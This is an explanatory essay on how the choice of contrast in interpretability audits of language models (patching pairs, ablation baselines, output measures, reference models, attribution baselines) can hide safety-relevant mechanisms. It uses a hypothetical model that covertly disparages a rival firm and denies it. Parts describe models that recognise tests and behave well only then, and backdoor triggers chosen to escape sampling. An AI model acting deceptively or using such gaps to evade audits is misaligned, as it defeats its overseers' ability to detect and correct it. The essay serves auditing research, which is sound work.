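# How the choice of contrast can hide safety-relevant mechanisms in AI model audits

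## What a contrast is and why audits depend on one

An alignment audit examines an AI model, usually a large language model, for goals or tendencies that its developers did not intend and that may never appear in ordinary use. Auditors look mainly for hidden objectives (aims the model pursues without stating them), deceptive dispositions (tendencies to mislead users or developers under some conditions) and latent knowledge (information the model holds internally but does not state). They may question the model, read its training data or study its internal computations.

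Researchers practise auditing on models whose hidden properties someone already knows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran the same year. A red team trained a language model to have a hidden objective and not to reveal it. Blue teams, who did not know the objective, then had to find it.

Auditors are usually in the same position as the blue teams. An engineer tracing a wrong answer can compare it with the right one, but an auditor starts with neither. The model may answer geography questions and write code correctly, and behave objectionably only when a conversation turns to one company or political party. Until the auditor has seen that behaviour, she cannot say what the model should have done instead, so she does not know what to compare.

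Suppose that during training, a chat model picks up a habit of disparaging its developer's main rival, a software firm called Marlow. When a user asks about the habit, the model denies it. It behaves well on every other subject.

To find what produces the habit, the auditor needs a contrast, which is a pair of conditions whose difference her analysis tries to explain. The conditions can be two inputs, two internal values, two outputs or two models. The condition that stands for "normal" or "absent" is the baseline, and the contrasts in one analysis are its contrast set. A blind spot is a mechanism missing from the result, either because it stays the same on both sides of every contrast in the set or because the analysis doesn't register its effect.

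### Inside the model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes it through a stack of layers. Each layer consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and blocks of neurons (MLPs), which transform the information at a single position. The numbers these components produce on a given input are the model's internal activations. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

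Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. Then they fine-tune it, continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to turn it into a polite assistant. The hostility to Marlow could have entered at either stage.

Single activations are hard to read because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's internal values that respond to a recognisable property of the text, such as a mention of a company or a hostile tone. One tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a large dictionary of them and rewrites the model's internal values as a sum of a few. A simpler tool is the probe, a classifier that researchers train on internal values to separate two labelled classes of text, such as true and false statements. It is often just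 a weighted sum with a threshold. The two classes form a contrast, which the researchers have to choose.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is a way to find which of a model's components produce a difference in behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations in one run of a model with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing how the output changes.

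For the Marlow case the auditor writes an input x, "In one word, Marlow's software is", and a counterfactual input x′, "In one word, Denby's software is", where Denby is a software firm that does not compete with the developer. She also picks an output measure m, a single number that she can read off any run. Here m is the logit of "unreliable" minus the logit of "reliable". She then needs three runs:

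1. In the original run she gives the model x and records m. Say it comes to 3.0.
2. In the counterfactual run she gives the model x′ and saves the value that one component takes, a(x′). On this run m is −0.2.
3. In the patched run she gives the model x again, but when the computation reaches that component she replaces its value a(x) with a(x′) and lets everything downstream proceed. Say m now comes to 0.4.

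The effect of the patch is

E = m(run on x with component value a(x′)) − m(run on x)

which in this case is 0.4 − 3.0 = −2.6. The two inputs lay 3.2 points apart, and swapping one component closed 2.6 of them. The auditor repeats the patch for the other components and ends up with a map of where the difference between Marlow and Denby does its work.

Now suppose that nobody has thought of Marlow, and the auditor patches between "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Poland is", with m as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Warsaw". The component that carries the hostility to Marlow has the same idle value on both inputs, so a(x) = a(x′). Patching it changes nothing, and E = m(run on x) − m(run on x) = 0. Whenever the two values are equal, this holds for any model and any output measure, however much the component does in other conversations. In a real network the values would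 probably differ a little, but E would be so small that someone scanning thousands of components would still pass over it. Adding a hundred more countries would not help, because the component would be idle on those prompts too.

A component can also contribute heavily to the output on both inputs and still show zero effect in the comparison. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that do the same thing on both prompts, such as whatever makes the answer a country.

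The Marlow–Denby pair has the same kind of gap. Suppose the model disparages a company only if the text names a rival and the model is acting as the developer's own assistant. The pair varies the company and holds the role fixed. Patching identifies the component that responds to a rival's name but shows zero effect for the component that represents the role, although the disparagement depends on both. To find the role component, the auditor would need a pair that varies the role, for instance by using a system prompt that assigns the model to another firm.

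It also matters which run receives the other run's value. The formula above puts values from the counterfactual run into the original one, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. If the behaviour breaks, the component's own value was necessary to maintain it. In denoising, the auditor puts the Marlow value into the Denby run. If the model then disparages Denby too, that value was sufficient to restore the behaviour.

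These two tests can give different results. If a behaviour needs components A and B together, denoising either one alone has no effect, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. If A or B alone is enough, noising one leaves the other to carry the behaviour, so E is zero even though a(x) and a(x′) differ. This happens in real models, where backup heads take over part of the work when researchers disrupt certain attention heads. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70 percent of the lost contribution, so the original head still had a measurable effect but looked less important than it was. An E of zero therefore does not show that the two values are equal, although equal values always give zero.

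### Causal claims with a "rather than"

The effect that patching measures fits a form used by philosophers of causation, "c rather than c* causes e rather than e*". Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* (2012) defends this four-place form and offers a rough test for it, which is whether e* would have occurred if c* had. In his example, a railway switch has three settings. "Local" brings the train slowly to the station, "express" brings it there fast, and "broken" derails it. The switch is at "local" and the passengers arrive. The setting caused them to arrive if the alternative is "broken", but not if the alternative is "express", because they would have arrived anyway. Similarly, naming Marlow rather than Denby causes a hostile answer rather than a neutral one, but naming Marlow rather than a second rival whom the model also disparages does not.

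Changing the contrast can also change the causal verdict outside philosophers' examples. Weber and De Bal (2015), in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, discuss guinea pigs that are black if they carry the gene pair BB or Bb and white if they carry bb. Having BB causes an animal to be black if the alternative is bb, but not if the alternative is Bb. Courts avoid this ambiguity because the law supplies the alternative. Schaffer (2011) argues in *Contrastive Causation in the Law* that, in a liability case, the alternative to the defendant's breach of duty is that the defendant acted lawfully, and the alternative to the damage is an outcome in which the plaintiff came off better. Auditors have no comparable rule for how a model should have behaved on a topic they have not thought of.

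Philosophers disagree about whether causation itself has four places or whether only our talk about it does. Schaffer describes the second view as the orthodoxy he argues against, and he lists James Woodward among those who have defended some contrastive account. Woodward is best known for interventionism, which ties causes to what one could change by manipulating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the required manipulation as "surgical", meaning that any change in the effect must come about only through the supposed cause. Overwriting one component's value while keeping the input the same is about as close to that as an experimenter gets. An auditor need not settle the metaphysics, and Woodward (2014), in *Methodology, Ontology, and Interventionism*, suggests that questions about the ontology of causation can often be fruitfully recast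 as proposals about method. The contrastive form then becomes a modest and useful proposal that anyone who reports that a component causes a behaviour should name the alternative to each.

### Four places where a contrast enters

An auditor chooses contrasts in four places: the input pair, the replacement value, the output measure and the reference model. A good choice in one does not make up for a bad choice in another.

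The input pair is the most visible part of a contrast. Heimersheim and Nanda start from the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence shows where the model represents the language of the prompt. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark and recalls the fact. They advise small, narrow variations for exploring. For confirming a finding, they advise a wide range of prompts that vary every variable in the hypothesised circuit (the subset of components that supposedly produces the behaviour). That is sensible advice for someone who already has a behaviour to explain. The Marlow auditor doesn't have one yet, and nobody will write the revealing pair without thinking to ask about software companies, and about this one in particular.

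The replacement value does not have to come from a counterfactual input. Researchers also overwrite a component with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over a dataset (mean ablation), or they add random noise to the input and use the resulting run as the baseline. These methods still rely on a contrast, because the zeros, the average and the noise each serve as the "absent" condition.

- Zero has no special meaning as an activation, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, and knocking a component out affects everything it is relevant to, so the result does not isolate the hostility from, say, the fact that the text is in English.
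- An average depends on the dataset. If the auditor averages over prompts that all mention Marlow, the hostility is part of the average and the replacement hardly changes anything.
- Noise is sensitive to its strength. Heimersheim and Nanda report that at a level just slightly below the one in the original experiments the model could still recover the correct completion.

The auditor's choice of output measure determines which effects count. If she had measured the logit of "unreliable" minus the logit of "overpriced", the hostility would raise both, the two increases would roughly cancel, and E would be near zero even on the pair of inputs that ought to expose the habit. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend logit differences partly because of this cancelling. In their example, where the model must continue a sentence with "Mary" or "John", the difference between those two logits leaves out the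 components that only make the model predict a name. This helps a researcher who knows what she wants to exclude, but an auditor who doesn't know may exclude the mechanism she is looking for.

Other measures have other gaps. One that records only the rank of the top answer doesn't change if the hostility lifts "unreliable" from tenth place to third. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the whole distribution over next tokens, catches any such shift but also picks up a lot of irrelevant variation. A model that opens politely and becomes hostile to Marlow in its third sentence could pass every measure of the first word. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, which takes little compute, but some fail for the same reason. For example, probability and log-probability both saturate once the model is confident.

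Patching between two inputs involves only one model. Many audits compare the audited model with a second one, the reference model, and look for differences in behaviour or internals, which researchers call model diffing. The reference is usually the same model before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning introduced the Marlow habit, the earlier version lacks it and the comparison can reveal it. But perhaps the original training text was full of the developer's own marketing, and the earlier version already disparaged Marlow. Then the habit is a shared disposition, and comparing the two versions is as uninformative about it as comparing Paris with Warsaw. A model from an unrelated developer might well lack the habit, but it would also differ from the audited model in many other ways, and the auditor would have to work out which of those differences are worrying.

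## What formal arguments show a contrast can miss

When a patching experiment on a real model finds no effect, it is hard to tell whether there is none or the experiment missed it. Much of the argument about blind spots therefore relies on tiny invented circuits, where we know what each part does and can work out what a test would find.

### Components that the contrast holds constant

As the Marlow–Denby pair showed, a component with the same value on both inputs has no measured effect even if the behaviour depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda sketch another example, a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of the second word, and a neuron that receives "Nobel" and "Peace" together raises the logit of "Prize". If the auditor compares this prompt with "Nobel Garden", she misses the head, because it copies "Nobel" in both runs. She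 finds it if she compares the prompt with "Royal Peace" instead.

Patching a component that has the same value on both inputs changes nothing, and neither does patching a group of such components together. To detect their effects, an auditor needs a different input or a different replacement value.

### OR gates, AND gates and backups

Philosophers call it overdetermination when either of two causes is enough by itself. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if either rock is taken away, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds that neither broke the bottle.

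Suppose component C is a logic gate that combines components A and B, which are both 1 when the prompt names Marlow and both 0 when it names Denby. C can be the larger of the two (an OR gate) or the smaller (an AND gate). *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds the ADDER gate, where C is their sum. The table gives C before and after each patch.

| Patch | OR | AND | ADDER |
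|---|---|---|---|
| Noise A (Denby value into the Marlow run) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 2 → 1 |
| Noise A and B | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| Denoise A (Marlow value into the Denby run) | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Denoise A and B | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 2 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proves the pattern in the table, including that ADDER gates are visible in both directions. Running both directions therefore takes little extra work and can catch components that one direction misses. Mueller extends the advice to cases without a matched pair of inputs, where the researcher turns a component down when it is active, sets it to a high value when it is idle, and counts it as a cause if either step changes the behaviour.

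Noising and denoising together can still miss components when the gates are nested. Suppose the model disparages Marlow if A and B are both on, or if D and E are both on, and a mention of Marlow turns on all four. Noising A changes nothing because D and E still trigger the behavior, and denoising A changes nothing because B is still off. By symmetry, all four components score zero in both tests, and only patches to pairs find them. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model often used for such work, has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Mueller accepts that nobody can test every combination and suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. In the nested case, a greedy search would have nothing to start from, since no single component gives a signal.

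Mueller also concedes that as of 2024 nobody had found true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He says components usually add their contributions, so each has a measurable effect.

Backup heads are a related case. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the name. Removing all three lowers the model's margin for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three together with the eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

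A toy example shows why ordinary tests overlook the backup. Suppose a primary component P outputs 1, its backup Q outputs 1 − P, and the model outputs their sum. Normally P is 1, Q is 0 and the output is 1. Removing Q leaves the output at 1. Removing P raises Q to 1, so the output is still 1, and because the backup compensates perfectly here, P looks useless too. The output falls to 0 only when both are removed. Gong and colleagues prove that, as long as the rest of the model is intact, such a dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, its influence on the output and the effect of removing it. No score based on those measurements alone can tell the two apart.

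Gong and colleagues address this by adding a second contrast. They measure the effect of removing each candidate head twice, once with the primary heads in place and once without them, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows when the primary heads are gone. A randomly chosen backup head then outranks a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that looks only at the intact model. The gain depends on removing the right heads first. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 percent, which is worse than chance. An auditor who has not yet found the behaviour does not know which heads to remove first.

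A search does not always find a backup for a circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after the circuit for animacy (roughly, whether something is alive) was deleted from four models, a second search recovered almost nothing. The paper cautions that a backup might show up only with a different objective, different data or a much larger set of connections.

### Causal chains that do not carry through

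Auditors often work backwards from an output, keeping the components that affect it and then looking for what affects those. This assumes that if A affects B and B affects C, then A affects C. Mueller shows this is false with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. He survived because he ducked, and he ducked because of the boulder, but the boulder didn't cause his survival, since he would have survived without it.

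A model can have the same structure. Suppose a detector for rival companies switches on a hostile component, which adds 3 to the logit of "unreliable", and a politeness filter, which subtracts 3. Patching the detector with its Denby value switches both off, so the logit doesn't change. Patching only the hostile component lowers the logit by 3, and patching only the filter raises it by 3. An auditor who keeps only the components that change the answer when patched would drop the detector, the only part of the circuit from which she could learn that the hostility is about rivals. The model also gives similar answers about Marlow and Denby, so she may see no reason to start patching.

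Mueller found a real gap of this kind in Pythia 70M, a small open language model. Marks and colleagues had published a circuit of sparse autoencoder features for how the model predicts "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. One layer 3 feature in the circuit promotes the next item in a sequence. Nothing in the circuit fed into that feature, because the method kept only parts that changed the final prediction. Mueller reran the method, changing only the output measure to the activation of the layer 3 feature itself. This revealed a chain from layer 0 features for particular numbers, through layer 1 features for number sequences in any order, to layer 2 features for increasing sequences. The new circuit also showed that the layer 3 feature responds mainly to numerals, although Marks and colleagues had described a general mechanism for ordered lists.

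Keeping every local link has drawbacks. Mueller's new circuit also picked up features for a citation format that happened to be common in that dataset, and a graph with every local link would soon be too large to read. In a chain from A to B to C, A is certain to affect C if B lies on every path between them and A can push B to any value B can take. Mueller thinks single neurons, heads or features rarely meet these conditions, because many parallel routes connect one layer to the next. The model's entire internal state at the end of a layer does meet them, but it is too large to interpret.

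### Output measures that ignore the change

Mueller replies that components usually have a measurable effect, but detecting it requires a fine enough measure. Suppose four heads each add 1 to the margin of the model's preferred answer, and everything else subtracts 1.5, for a margin of 2.5. Removing any one head lowers the margin to 1.5, so the answer stays the same. If the auditor records only whether the answer flips, every head scores zero, and she sees an effect only when she removes three heads together.

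*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) shows this happening in working models that answer questions about images when the picture conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, switching off a group of 21 heads flipped some of the answers, and for 85.5 percent of those answers, switching off any one head alone was not enough. Removing individual heads still lowered the margin by between 0.2 and 1.7 points. The heads therefore behave like an ADDER gate followed by a threshold, where each head adds to the margin but the answer flips only when the total falls far enough. In PaliGemma 3B, only 35.3 percent of the flips required removing more than one head, and one head accounted for 60.3 percent of the group's effect, so the share of flips that single-head tests miss differs a good deal between the two models.

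Heads that push against the correct answer can also make an incomplete circuit look complete. If two heads each add 4 to the margin and a third subtracts 4, the total is 4. A circuit containing only one of the positive heads also scores 4, even though it omits the other two active heads. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem for judging circuits.

### Rare triggers and the number of contrasts

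All these cases assume that the auditor's inputs set the mechanism off at all. If she draws contrasts at random, the chance that they do is easy to work out. Call a contrast a hit if it activates the mechanism on one side only and the output measure registers the difference, and let p be the probability that a random contrast is a hit. One contrast misses with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the probability that all n of them miss is

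(1 − p)^n

which for small p is close to e^(−np). For p = 1/1,000 and n = 3,000 this comes to about 5 percent, which many auditors would accept. For p = 1/1,000,000 and n = 10,000 it is about 99 percent. Getting that down to 5 percent takes about 3 million contrasts, since np has to reach roughly 3. The same arithmetic limits what a clean result is worth, because 10,000 contrasts without a hit rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only values of p above about 3 in 10,000. A model that holds a million conversations a day would meet a one-in-a-million condition about once a day.

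The formula overstates the auditor's chance of sampling the trigger, because the prompts in real contrasts are rarely independent. If she produces 10,000 prompts by filling names into 20 templates, and the trigger depends on the kind of conversation, her sample is closer to 20 independent draws.

Knowledge about the trigger helps far more than extra sampling. One version of the Marlow habit appears only when the prompt names a rival and gives the model the role of the developer's own assistant. If each condition holds independently in one random contrast in a thousand, both hold in one in a million. An auditor who suspects that the role matters can fix it in every prompt, which raises p to 1/1,000 and lowers the number of contrasts needed to 3,000. If she also suspects that the habit concerns companies and has a list of 500 rivals, she can try them all. Such suspicions could come from training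 data, a product's system prompts or a user's complaint.

Random sampling is the wrong assumption for a system that reacts to being audited. The formula treats p as a fixed property of the inputs, but a model that has learned to recognise tests and behave well during them has p = 0 in the audit whatever its rate in deployment, so (1 − p)^n is 1 for every n. Someone who plants a backdoor can likewise choose a trigger, such as a long password, that no plausible sample will contain. In both cases the auditor has to reason about what the system or its maker is responding to. For a model that recognises tests, the useful contrast is between a prompt that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use.

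### Values that no input produces

Mueller's suggestion of injecting high values into idle components might let an auditor switch on each component in turn and watch what happens, without first finding a trigger such as the prompt about Marlow. But an injected value can put a network into a state that no prompt would produce, and the network may then do things it never does by itself.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that ordinary patching eventually produces combinations of internal values that no natural input of the same class produces, unless the natural values fill a box whose sides line up with the neurons. Suppose that, across all natural inputs of one class, the values of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value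 from the first input into the run on the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also tested three widely used techniques, including sparse autoencoders, and found that each moved internal values away from their natural distribution.

Patched values that differ from natural ones sometimes do no harm, because the later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues construct a case where the difference matters. Three units each output zero unless their input is positive, and a positive total means class A. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and natural class B inputs activate none. A researcher adds the average difference between the classes to the class B values, a common test of whether that direction represents the distinction. Both class B inputs flip to class A, as hoped. But for one of them, the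 entire total of 0.5 comes from the third unit, which no natural input of either class activates. When Grant and colleagues move the patched value to the nearest mixture of natural class A values, that input no longer flips to class A.

An artificial value can also pass every test and still make the network behave wrongly in other contexts. In an extension of the same example, the patched network answers A when a number supplied by the context is below 0.75 and C when it is above. The unpatched network never answers C while that number is under 1. Ruling out such errors would mean checking every context, which Grant and colleagues call infeasible. They show that an extra training objective for one patching method can bring patched values closer to natural ones, and this did not reduce the method's accuracy in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They add that a smaller distance lowers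 the risk of activating a hidden path but does not remove it.

The choice of replacement value matters outside toy networks too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in language models from three families. Zeroing the neurons led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with ones from other inputs.

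If an injected value makes the model disparage Marlow, the auditor may have found the habit, or she may have activated a mechanism that no user could trigger. She can settle the question by finding a prompt that produces the same state. If she tries 10,000 prompts and none does, the question stays open, because the trigger may be rare.

### Circuits with proofs

Checking a circuit on sampled inputs says nothing definite about the inputs in between. Neural network verification closes that gap by proving that a network's output stays within set limits for every input in a continuous region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use it to find circuits. Let f_G(z) be the full network's output on input z, and let f_C(z) be the circuit's output, with everything outside the circuit fixed at a constant such as zero. The circuit is input-robust over a region Z if

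|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

where δ is a tolerance that the researcher picks. To check this, Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the full network into one double network with a shared input, and have a verifier program prove that the two outputs never drift further apart than δ. They start from the whole network and try to remove one component at a time, and a removal stands only if the proof still goes through.

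A second guarantee, patching robustness, covers the choice of replacement values. The circuit's input stays fixed, while the components outside the circuit can take any values that an input from the region would give them. The circuit must stay within δ of the full network for all of these values, so the researcher doesn't have to rely on a single baseline such as zero or the average.

Circuits built without proofs often fail these standards. On a network that reads handwritten digits, Hadad and colleagues found that only 19.2 percent of circuits checked on sampled inputs held up across the surrounding region. For patching robustness, 58.0 percent of circuits found with zeros as the replacement passed, as did 55.7 percent of those found with averages. The circuits built with proofs always passed, because the method guarantees it, and were similar in size. Finding one took about 10 minutes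 on the digit network and about 50 minutes on an image classifier, while the sampling method took less than a second.

The digit network has 31 neurons and 10,479 parameters. The others have 8 to 72 filters, the units Hadad and colleagues chose to keep or remove. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proof and verification methods for circuits currently work only on small models because they are hard to scale to transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

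The regions are also small. In the main experiments, each circuit's certificate covers three test images and everything within 0.01 per pixel of them for the digits, or 0.015 for the photographs, a change that is almost invisible. When Hadad and colleagues widened the digit region to 0.05, the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.75 of the 31 neurons. A proof over a wide region may therefore be possible only for a "circuit" that is nearly the whole network and explains very little. The certificates also tolerate some change in the output. For the digits, the logit of the correct class could differ by up to 2.0, and the scores of the other classes could change by any amount.

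An auditor has more reason to worry about what the procedure deletes. If a component's output stays at zero throughout the region, fixing it at zero changes nothing, so the algorithm removes the component and the proof still holds. A certificate over prompts about capital cities would be valid for a circuit that leaves out the components behind the model's hostility to Marlow.

Even a proof that covers every possible input may not identify the mechanism. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network of six components whose combined output always equals its second input. One component alone reproduces that output, and so does a circuit made of two others. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but interchangeable circuits in trained transformers too. The toy network also contains a three-component circuit that fails if any one component is removed but still works if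 a particular two are removed together. Someone who tested only single removals would wrongly conclude that all three were necessary.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee, that a circuit stays the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find it. The paper warns that readers could mistake such circuits for complete accounts of a model's behaviour, when the guarantee holds only for one dataset and one kind of edit. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) comes closer to what an auditor needs. It uses a solver to check whether a circuit matches a simple symbolic program throughout a declared domain, and the solver can return a counterexample if it doesn't. Nobody has to think of the counterexample in advance, but it always comes from the domain the researcher declared. Attempts to verify circuits as researchers found them also failed, so the project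 installed a known program as the circuit's attention mechanism and verified that instead.

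## Unstated baselines in attribution methods

Activation patching requires an auditor to specify both sides of a contrast, but some newer tools seem not to. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) presents a method for finding circuits that needs no "manually-crafted examples". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents one that works from a single run on one prompt, without patching. An auditor who has not thought of the relevant case, let alone a counterpart to contrast it with, would have good reason to want such a tool.

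Even with the tool, an auditor would still have to choose a prompt that triggers the mechanism. The tool also has to divide the output into contributions, and a contribution is defined only relative to what the output would have been without it. The value used to represent its absence is a baseline, even if nobody chose it. This is easy to check in attribution methods, which assign each input or component a share of the output, because their formulas are short.

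### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, put the baseline into the formula. Let f be the model's output, x the input and x′ a baseline input of the same shape, such as a black image. The credit that goes to input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

In words, we move in a straight line from the baseline to the input, measure at every point how sensitive the output is to input i, average those sensitivities, and multiply by the distance that input i travelled. The credits then satisfy a property called completeness:

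Σ IG_i = f(x) − f(x′)

The method explains the difference between the outputs at x and at the baseline x′, so changing x′ changes which difference it explains. For example, let f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ and x = (0, 1). The sensitivities to x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 3 everywhere, so averaging them has no effect and we can calculate the credits directly.

| Baseline x′ | f(x) − f(x′) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
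| (0, 0) | 3 − 0 = 3 | (0 − 0) × 2 = 0 | (1 − 0) × 3 = 3 |
| (1, 1) | 3 − 5 = −2 | (0 − 1) × 2 = −2 | (1 − 1) × 3 = 0 |

Suppose f is a hostility score, x₂ is 1 if the prompt names Marlow, and x₁ is 1 if it names a second rival. When a prompt that names only Marlow is compared with one that names nobody, Marlow gets all the credit. When it is compared with one that names both rivals, Marlow gets none, and the only finding is that leaving out the second rival lowered the score by 2. Both attributions are correct, but an auditor who saw only the second would conclude that Marlow's name plays no part.

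The zero in the bottom right corner comes from the factor (x_i − x′_i). As with patching, an input that equals its baseline value gets zero credit, no matter how sensitive the model is to it.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the use of a baseline on the grounds that people also assign blame by imagining the cause absent. They recommend a baseline on which the output is close to zero. The credits then add up to roughly the output, f(x), so we can read them as shares of it without mentioning the baseline. This may explain some of the confidence in contrast-free explanation. The total is correct, but each credit still depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image and the photograph shows a black glove, the glove's pixels get no credit even if the network recognises the glove by them.

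### Formulas with a hidden zero

Gradient times input is a simpler method with no baseline in its formula. It multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input, x_i × ∂f/∂x_i. For the example above it gives (0 × 2, 1 × 3) = (0, 3), the same answer integrated gradients gave with baseline (0, 0). Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, observe that we can read the formula as using an implicit zero baseline, since x_i equals (x_i − 0). This explains why an input of zero never gets credit.

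Layer-wise relevance propagation hides its zero more thoroughly. It starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it fed into the next layer. Ancona and colleagues prove that a common version equals gradient times input with one change. Where a unit applies a nonlinear function g to its total input z, the method replaces the slope of g with g(z)/z. A related method called DeepLIFT, which has an explicit baseline, uses

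[g(z) − g(z̄)] / (z − z̄)

where z̄ is the unit's total input on the baseline run. If z̄ = 0 and g(0) = 0, this becomes g(z)/z. In a network without bias terms (constants that a unit adds to its total input whatever the prompt), an all-zero input sets every z̄ to zero, so the two methods coincide.

The hidden assumption that an activation function outputs zero at zero is false for the sigmoid, which outputs 0.5 there. At z = 0.01, the ratio g(z)/z is therefore about 50, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that relevance propagation failed to produce meaningful attributions on networks with sigmoid units.

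Bias terms cause a different gap between the attributions and the output. If f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4, the output at (0, 1) is 7, but gradient times input attributes only 3 to the inputs and leaves out the bias term of 4. A tendency that the network shows on every prompt could be entirely in the unattributed part of the output.

Using the slope alone avoids a baseline of zero, but the slope has its own baseline, which is the same input changed by a tiny amount. Ancona and colleagues give an example with two investments, $100,000 that grows by a factor of 1.05 and $1,000 that grows by a factor of 10. An investor can use the slopes, 1.05 and 10, to decide where to put the next dollar. The products, $105,000 and $10,000, are what each investment returned compared with having invested nothing. The slope's baseline can hide an input's effect. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function that rises from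 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although x is the only thing that raised the output. Similarly, a model that is already certain to call Marlow unreliable could look insensitive to Marlow's name.

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, do better on some of the circuits where patching fails. To compute them, we switch the features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual ones, record how much each switch changes the output, and average over all possible orders. In an OR gate with both inputs on and a baseline with both off, whichever input comes first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each gets an average of ½. In the nested case, where patching any one of the four components had no effect, each gets ¼. The drawback is the amount of computation. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a single order takes as many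 runs as there are features, and n features have n! orders.

The choice of baseline determines which features can get credit. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe an applicant who has been refused a loan. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things she can change, such as her education. They present this as a useful option, and it is useful to the applicant. But the same baseline would hide any effect of age from someone checking whether the lender discriminates by age.

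In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They leave out methods that trace a model's internal mechanisms, so we have to look for the baseline in each tool that auditors of language models use.

### What it means for a sparse feature to be off

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as

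x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, each a is how strongly that feature fires on this text, and b is a constant vector that most designs include. Nearly all the a's are zero on any given token. Researchers remove a feature by setting its a to zero, so the baseline is the feature being inactive.

There is a good case for using zero as the baseline for a sparse feature. Zero is arbitrary for an ordinary activation, but a sparse feature is at zero on almost all text, and training pushes it there wherever it isn't needed to rebuild the activation. The contrast between the feature firing and not firing therefore has a fairly clear meaning, and it needs no second prompt. An auditor who runs a Marlow prompt and sees a hostility feature fire can switch it off and watch the answer change without knowing about Denby. However, switching off one feature while leaving on the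 features that usually fire with it may still put the model in a state that no prompt produces, as Grant and colleagues showed for patching.

Switching off an autoencoder feature removes that feature's contribution but leaves the bias b, a constant vector that the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction. Suppose a company trains its autoencoder on conversations in which the model always plays the company's own assistant, and this role adds the same vector r to every activation. The autoencoder could represent the role with a feature that is active on every token. But training penalises each active feature and usually doesn't penalise b, so it favours adding r to b instead. The role then has no feature, and switching every feature off leaves it in place. If the model disparages rivals only when it plays the assistant, the auditor could find the feature for rivals and miss the role.

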